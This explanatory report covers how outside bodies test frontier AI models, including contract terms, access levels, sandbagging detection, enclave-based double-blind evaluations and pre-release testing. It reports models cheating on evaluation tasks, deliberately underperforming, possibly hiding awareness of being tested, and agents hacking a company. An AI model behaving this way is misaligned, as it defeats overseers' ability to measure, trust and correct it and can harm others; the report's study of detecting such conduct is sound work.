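# Independent testing of AI models: access, disclosure and publication of results

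## Who tests AI models from outside and why the terms matter

Independent evaluation, or third-party evaluation, is the testing or review of an AI model or its developer by a body that the developer neither owns nor manages. The developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test their own systems and publish some of the results. Since 2023 several have also given outsiders access to look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour such as deception. Developers mostly grant this access by private contract, so the contract's terms affect what the outsiders see and how much the public learns.

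In June 2026 OpenAI gave early access to a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon". As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained, this is the length of task that the model completes half the time, estimated from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same testing software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its standard practice, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence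 interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting these findings. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reported that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that they should not treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI approved the findings and described similar misbehaviour in a document of its own. If it had blocked the findings, outsiders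 might never have known they existed.

### Four activities that go by the same name

METR had pre-deployment access, meaning it could use the model before the public could. But a developer can put a model to work on its own code long before selling it, and some of the incidents METR considered came from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of models. OpenAI gave its own account in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Outside findings often reach readers only as a short summary in such a card, though some evaluators also post full reports on their own websites.

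When outsiders are said to have "tested" a model, they may have done quite different kinds of work. Much of it measures capability, meaning what the model can do if somebody tries hard to bring it out. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training they use. For some of these tests the developer supplies a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model knows. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried out biological scenarios they had devised on a helpful-only model and scored how far its guidance would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves. Evaluators also measure what a model tends to do. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its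 developer's intentions. Its *Scheming research* lists strategic deception and sabotage among the things the group looked for in GPT-5.6 Sol.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, for instance by finding a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. They can also attack other systems. In March 2026, METR published a red-teaming exercise against the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot rule one out, because other testers or more time might have found it.

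Sometimes an evaluator runs few tests or none and reviews the developer's own evidence. OpenAI arranged such a review before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and development and found that the text did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Reviewers mostly work from what the developer has chosen to measure, but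 they can ask for more. During its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

Finally, an audit checks whether a company keeps its commitments and meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims. It uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" to mean either or both. The paper argues that auditors should look at the whole company, including its information security and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer.

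METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. That is a judgement about the model. Checking whether OpenAI follows the rulebook would take an audit, which METR did not claim to have carried out.

### Who does the work

The non-profits are small and specialised. METR, founded by Beth Barnes and based in Berkeley, California, focuses on long autonomous tasks and the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research studies scheming, and SecureBio tests what models know about biology, for example with its Virology Capabilities Test. Transluce builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it said it would next examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward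 hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

Commercial evaluators include Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs; Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings; and the consulting firm Accenture. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, both found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The same evaluators tend to recur. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers, and said it had given third-party assessors early versions of its o3 model.

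Academics and individual testers often work without an invitation, on publicly available products. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that extracted personal information in a model's training data and others that stole parts of a commercial language model. Freedom to Tinker reported that he also described the process for disclosing flaws as improvised, because when a flaw affects every company that builds on a model, it is unclear whom the finder should tell. Speakers at the workshop repeated researchers' demand, made in an open letter earlier that year, for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

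### Who holds the evidence

For all of these evaluators, the developer controls the model and most of the information about it, and usually writes the contract when access is private. The public, however, needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information. Developers that grant more access do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

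Even when everyone acts in good faith, a company that competes on speed has reasons to decide that a model is safe enough, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. An outside evaluator is useful partly because it has no launch date to meet. But if the company can end the evaluator's access or strike out its findings, the evaluator faces some of the same pressure.

Developers also have good reasons for keeping things secret. Details of how they test for help with chemical or biological weapons could help someone who wants such a weapon, and details of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Each outsider who handles an unreleased model also adds to the risk that its secrets could leak or be stolen. METR (2026) therefore sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they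 refer to it by a codename. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions information about computing power and training. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a deletion is justified or merely convenient for the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the deletions, and did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*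 (2026), he argued that the details would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster and so increased the risk that worries METR. That is a serious reason, but it leaves readers to take METR's word where they would once have taken Anthropic's. This is an improvement, although readers still can't check the missing evidence themselves.

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

The dates of METR's own work below come from the list of evaluations that METR keeps and from METR's *Featured Research*.

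- 17 March 2023: METR, at the time a project called ARC Evals, reported on GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers.
- December 2023: ARC Evals became an independent organisation, according to Wikipedia's *METR*.
- August to October 2024: METR published evaluations of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 12 February 2025: METR published its first listed evaluation without a developer's involvement, of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.
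- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, which VentureBeat covered.
- 28 October 2025: METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
- 19 November 2025: OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators.
- 19 May 2026: METR published METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.
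- 26 June 2026: METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- 26 August 2026: METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported.
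- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### What testing cannot yet establish

Better terms alone would not make the tests good. After the White House accord, evaluators told NPR that their methods are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a bare model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz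 of Transluce would not say how much testing is enough, because that depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who can access it.

Existing tests are also becoming less useful for measuring AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol was one case, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported more generally, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

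A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe that nobody is watching. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Transformer pointed out that the model could be worse at recognising tests, or could recognise them without saying so. Testers cannot tell which from the text the model produces.

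Mallen still sees some value in testing. He told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Stosz counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated overtly and that OpenAI had caught and reported other misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. But METR wrote that it could become more worried if a later model shows much less misbehaviour, because training may have taught the model to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to rule that out with a traditional test before release, since doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

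## What each level of access lets an evaluator find out

An evaluator who can only use a model's public chat window learns less about the model than one who can retrain it or read the company's own test records. The current debate over how much less began with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At that time, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading proprietary models had little more than black-box access, meaning they could choose the inputs and see the outputs.

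White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output). It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Grey-box access allows only some of this. The paper also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

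The main argument is that no black-box test, including red-teaming, can rule out a failure, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Gradients let an evaluator search for failures systematically. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, where they could see the gradients, and then tried them on the closed ones. Activations may even provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, an evaluator can only collect cases in which the model does or doesn't pander. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be a liberal or a conservative, the evaluator would have much stronger grounds for saying that the model doesn't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that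 the tools for reading activations are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an open problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the necessary minimum because an evaluator can apply the same test to any model, the developer runs less risk, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access, which depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

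### Six kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, divides these broad categories into a finer list of permissions. The table draws on both papers and is ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest access, though documents and logs are a different kind of evidence from the rest.

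| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the product on sale gives a harmful answer or completes a dangerous task | What the model could do without its safeguards; that a failure never occurs | Little more than any customer creates |
| Safeguards switched off, or a helpful-only model | A better estimate of what the model can do, and how much the safeguards hold back | Whether a low score reflects inability or concealment | Misuse of the model; leaked ways round the safeguards |
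| Raw chain of thought | That the model wrote out a plan to cheat or underperform | That no such plan exists when the text looks innocent | Loss of intellectual property |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompting fails to bring out; how easily further training removes safeguards | Why the model did worse before the training | Leaked training sets and methods of attack |
| Weights and activations | Weak points that only a gradient search finds; internal traces of concepts such as deception | A guarantee that the model is safe | Theft or reconstruction of the model |
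| Documents, logs and interviews | How the developer trained and tested the model and responded to warnings | Abilities that nobody at the company has measured | Exposure of trade secrets and details of safeguards |

### A model that refuses every question

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology through the public interface, and the model scores zero because it refuses them all. The model may not know the answers. It may know them but have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the questions. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do.

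The evaluator can't use this result to tell the explanations apart, because each of them predicts it. A model thoroughly trained to refuse will turn down all 200 questions whether or not it knows the answers. The odds between two explanations after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of how likely each made the result. Here that ratio is close to one, so the odds barely change, and running the same test again doesn't help.

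The zero still shows that a customer who asked these questions in this form would have got no dangerous answers. It is much weaker evidence about other wordings or rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Limits on how many questions a customer can send make larger samples harder to collect.

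To learn more, the evaluator needs access to the model without its safeguards. Switching off the filters shows whether they caused the refusals. If the refusals continue, the evaluator can test a helpful-only model. If this version answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly, the model had the knowledge and the refusals hid it. OpenAI has let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity try models with and without safeguards, and the difference between the two scores is a measure of what the safeguards achieve.

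But the helpful-only model might answer every question and get only 50 right, which is what guessing would give with four options. Refusal then can't be the whole explanation, which leaves ignorance and sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against explicit refusals could itself produce a model that underperforms covertly.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, may settle whether the model is sandbagging. If the model writes that it recognises the correct answer and will choose another, the evaluator has direct evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI gave several organisations this text for GPT-5 because some cases might not be detectable any other way. A chain of thought with no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence that the model is not doing it. Casper and colleagues cite research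 showing that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to reflect how they reached them, and a model may underperform without writing anything about it.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested which methods detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when a model's text doesn't reveal it. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two using transcripts, prompting and probes (simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations). It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. The probes pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also produced false positives because of harmless quirks the first team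 had trained into the other models, such as a tendency to use double negatives.

Fine-tuning worked better. Training on a single correctly answered question from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The second team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on questions from other tests did not work. The paper also cautions that models with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without having been trained to.

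In the biology example, the evaluator should ask for the helpful-only model and then for permission to fine-tune it on a few correct answers. If the score rises from 50 to 180, the evaluator may not know whether the model was sandbagging or just needed a demonstration. This hardly matters for a decision about release, because either way someone could bring out the ability. If the score stays at 50, it is much more plausible, though not certain, that the model lacks the ability.

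The developer's records can support or undermine that conclusion. If the company removed most virology papers from the training data, the evaluator has reason to expect the model to know little virology. If the company's own testers got 180 answers out of the same model, the evaluator knows that their elicitation failed. Even a brief statement from the developer helps. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to trust the attestation, since checking it would have required the underlying reports.

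### What only the records can show

Testing a finished model can't show what its developer saw during training and chose to do about it. Casper and colleagues write that evaluators can use this information to find shortcuts, trace a fault to a dataset or decision, and choose tests that the company hasn't run.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 shows how the scope of access limits what investigators can conclude. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board the company's agents had used to coordinate. This let them say what the agents did, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI itself reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run behind the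 model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. Outsiders have had no comparable opportunity to examine that training.

Apollo Research expects that a tendency to scheme could appear midway through training and then become hidden before release, when evaluators usually test. On 5 July 2026 it proposed a remedy with three tiers, which it calls a training-run assessment. In the first tier, outsiders would test intermediate versions of the model. In the second, they would get access to the training data, the reward signals and the model's behaviour during training. In the third, they would review what the developer did each time it noticed a problem. Apollo worries that each correction could be reasonable while a long series of them teaches the model to produce nicer-looking reasoning.

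Apollo has tried the first tier on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the task's grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This is a single scenario, but testing only the last version would have missed the change.

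Interviews can fill gaps in the records, since staff know about decisions that nobody wrote down. But an evaluator who relies on interviews alone has to trust the company's account.

### How much access to ask for

Charnock and colleagues group the permissions into three Access Levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to do the work:

- **Access Level 1** includes the helpful-only model, raw chain of thought, intermediate versions of the model and the ability to switch filters off. Evaluators get limited information about training data and at least 20 business days.
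- **Access Level 2** adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, and a detailed account of the developer's own tests.
- **Access Level 3** adds activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts. Evaluators get more than 20 business days.

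The paper suggests Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 for such jumps when the decision to release depends on the results. It relates the levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

The evaluator in the biology example could rule out simple refusal at Level 1 but would need Level 2 to test properly for sandbagging. The probabilities at Level 2 also help in studying rare failures, because an evaluator can see how likely the model is to give a specified answer, even one that might appear only once in thousands of samples.

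More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, can be very hard to find by questioning the model, even if the evaluator has the whole training set. A large collection of internal reports is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it, and some have had about that long.

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. Developers have already granted parts of it, including fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers in Britain and the United States the design and known weaknesses of some filters. But for Level 3, Charnock and colleagues found no case, in public information up to January 2026, in which outside evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. In *Double Blind Evals*,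 Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but they don't name any of these evaluators. They add that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as those working as its employees.

### The developers' objections

Developers worry most that someone will steal a model's weights. A leading model's weights are very expensive to produce, and anyone who copied them could run the model without safeguards. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees only the probabilities of the next word can work out details of the model's size and architecture, and that activations and gradients might allow someone to recover some of the weights.

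Methods can leak too. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to defeat its safeguards learns a way of doing so that others could use, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes up the time of staff, who may have no experience of it. Some objections to access are not about security. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

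Their technical solution is an interface that lets an evaluator run almost any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights, which they call "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the evaluator develops a test on a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one. For work that needs more freedom, evaluators could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues add standard security measures: accounts that expire, access only to what a person's task requires, logs of every file opened, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices.

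The proposed contractual safeguards are modelled on financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements, work under written terms of engagement and face legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level posed by a developer's own employees. They suggest that employees may even pose a greater risk, because AI companies keep hiring each other's researchers.

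I see no reason in these replies to treat secrecy as a general barrier to deeper access, but the replies are less complete than they sound.

Casper and colleagues say that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface is an open research problem. They also doubt whether a company could hold visiting auditors to its rules as firmly as it holds employees without legal backing.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

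When evaluators test a model through its developer's interface, the developer receives the questions in plain text. If those questions end up in training data, later models may score well because they have seen the test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log the questions have long kept them confidential. Trask and colleagues reply that the questions could still leak by accident despite such promises.

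In August 2026 Google and several partners reported a pilot meant to protect both the developer and the evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Gemini model, on prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Both sides used PySyft, a program from the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, to coordinate the exchange.

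The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the test prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
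3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed record of the software it is running, and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions to practise on.
5. Both upload their material, blacking out any code they want to keep secret. A tool checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reviews what the other has submitted. Nothing runs until both approve.
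7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they chose beforehand.

The check in the third step is called hardware attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing records. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise a genuine signature. As the enclave starts up, the system computes a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. The chip signs a record of all the hashes. Each side then confirms that the signature is genuine, that the record contains a random number it has just supplied (so nobody can pass off an old record as new), and that the hashes match the software it agreed to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public code to work out what the hashes should be. Neither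 side uploads its secrets until these checks are complete.

The pilot fell short of this design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code remained, and AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build requires private signing keys, although its source code is open and Google publishes the expected fingerprints. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation record.

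This matters because enclaves are supposed to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud provider, assuming the provider doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer of the model being tested. Isaac and colleagues say that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the weaker claim that the pilot made it much harder for Google to see them, since AVERI still had to trust Google's hidden code and its verification service. Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights Google loaded were the same as those its customers use.

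The pilot gave AVERI only black-box access to Gemini, so it could submit questions and see the answers but not examine the model itself. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then sent Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how Gemini had performed.

The 2026 pilot was still an advance on the 2024 demonstration by Anthropic and the UK institute, because it protected assets that both sides had reason to guard. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial used only public material. That trial ran GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

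Enclaves could also support deeper tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose platform hosts enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain for grey-box evaluation, in which the auditor's code runs against the weights inside the enclave and only the agreed results come out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology protects test questions differently. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that under a programme the institute launched in July 2026, developers can submit models for testing on hidden datasets in a closed environment. Participants in this programme have to trust a government body, whereas the pilot's participants trusted hardware and Google.

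Scale remains a problem for enclaves. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need many machines working together under the same protection. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they took from the chipmaker NVIDIA and did not measure in the pilot. They found the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

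## Testing before release

Outside evaluators usually receive a model in the last few weeks before its release, while the developer is still changing it. Non-profits and governments follow much the same steps in testing it, and each step can weaken the result.

### From invitation to publication

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five weeks and invites an outside group to test how well the model can break into computer networks. The group first signs a non-disclosure agreement, as OpenAI's outside assessors do. The developer has already shaped the results by choosing which risks to have tested, because outsiders will have nothing to report about the others.

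The two sides then agree on the scope. OpenAI says it leaves this fairly open, letting outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the tests covered subjects including hacking, scheming, planning laboratory work and carrying out long tasks alone. Even so, a narrow scope limits what the results can show. If the group in the example tests only attacks on office networks, a poor score doesn't show whether the model could attack a factory.

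In the second week the group receives a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point during its development. Where a test requires it, OpenAI also shares some of its own results and promises not to retain the evaluator's data. But the developer may keep training the model, so customers may get a stronger version than the one the group tested. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Some people argued that it was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traced part of the disagreement to tests of an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners had received.

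The group now has about two weeks for the tests themselves, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Too little time mostly lowers the measured ability, because evaluators have fewer chances to improve their prompts and tools or to let the model work for longer. A criminal with six months may therefore get a model to do something it failed to do in a two-week test.

In the fourth week the group sends its findings to the developer, which checks them for mistakes and confidential information. If the group has found a way past a safeguard, the developer may be able to fix the safeguard. But the fix creates another version of the model, and the group would have to repeat its tests to learn whether the fix works and whether it broke something else. With a week left, the group will probably repeat only a few of them.

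The developer then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI says outside assessments help inform its decisions, but the contract excerpts it has published give assessors no power to delay a release. A developer that receives the group's most worrying result two days before launch may just add a paragraph to the system card, because that is much easier than postponing the release. The group could reduce this risk by reporting serious findings as soon as it has them and by agreeing with the developer beforehand which results would delay the launch.

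Publication comes last, so most readers hear of the findings when the decision has already been made.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the group also tried 300 times to get a dangerous answer from the finished product and never succeeded. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. At any higher rate, seeing no failures would be even less likely.

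Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the group would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. With only ten clean runs, the exact formula gives a bound of 26%.

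By the same arithmetic, an attacker who can try 300 times against a model that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real use may also be worse than the bound suggests, since the formula accounts only for bad luck in the sample. It assumes that the runs are independent and resemble what users will do. Three hundred attempts built from 30 questions, each asked ten times, give much less information about unfamiliar wordings than 300 different questions would. Attackers look for the inputs most likely to work and share the ones that do. Customers hold longer conversations than testers and connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. The model may behave better when it detects a test, and whoever grades the answers may miss a failure. A red team that picks the hardest prompts it can think of, however, may see more failures than ordinary customers would.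 The 3/n formula can't correct for any of this, so a developer shouldn't quote the bound as the failure rate of its product.

### What the British and American institutes test and publish

Governments became involved in pre-release testing through voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described such memoranda as not legally binding.

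Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before launching it in June 2024, MeriTalk reported. In November 2024, the UK and US institutes published the results of their first joint test, which covered an upgraded version of the same model. They had tested it before release but published the results about four weeks after Anthropic put it on sale.

The American agreements now cover five companies. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced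 or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

NIST announced that total without listing the models or the results, so the US government may know a good deal that the public doesn't. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

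Some of CAISI's work does become public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends, which the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models. They answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best managed about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. (The extra S stands for the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

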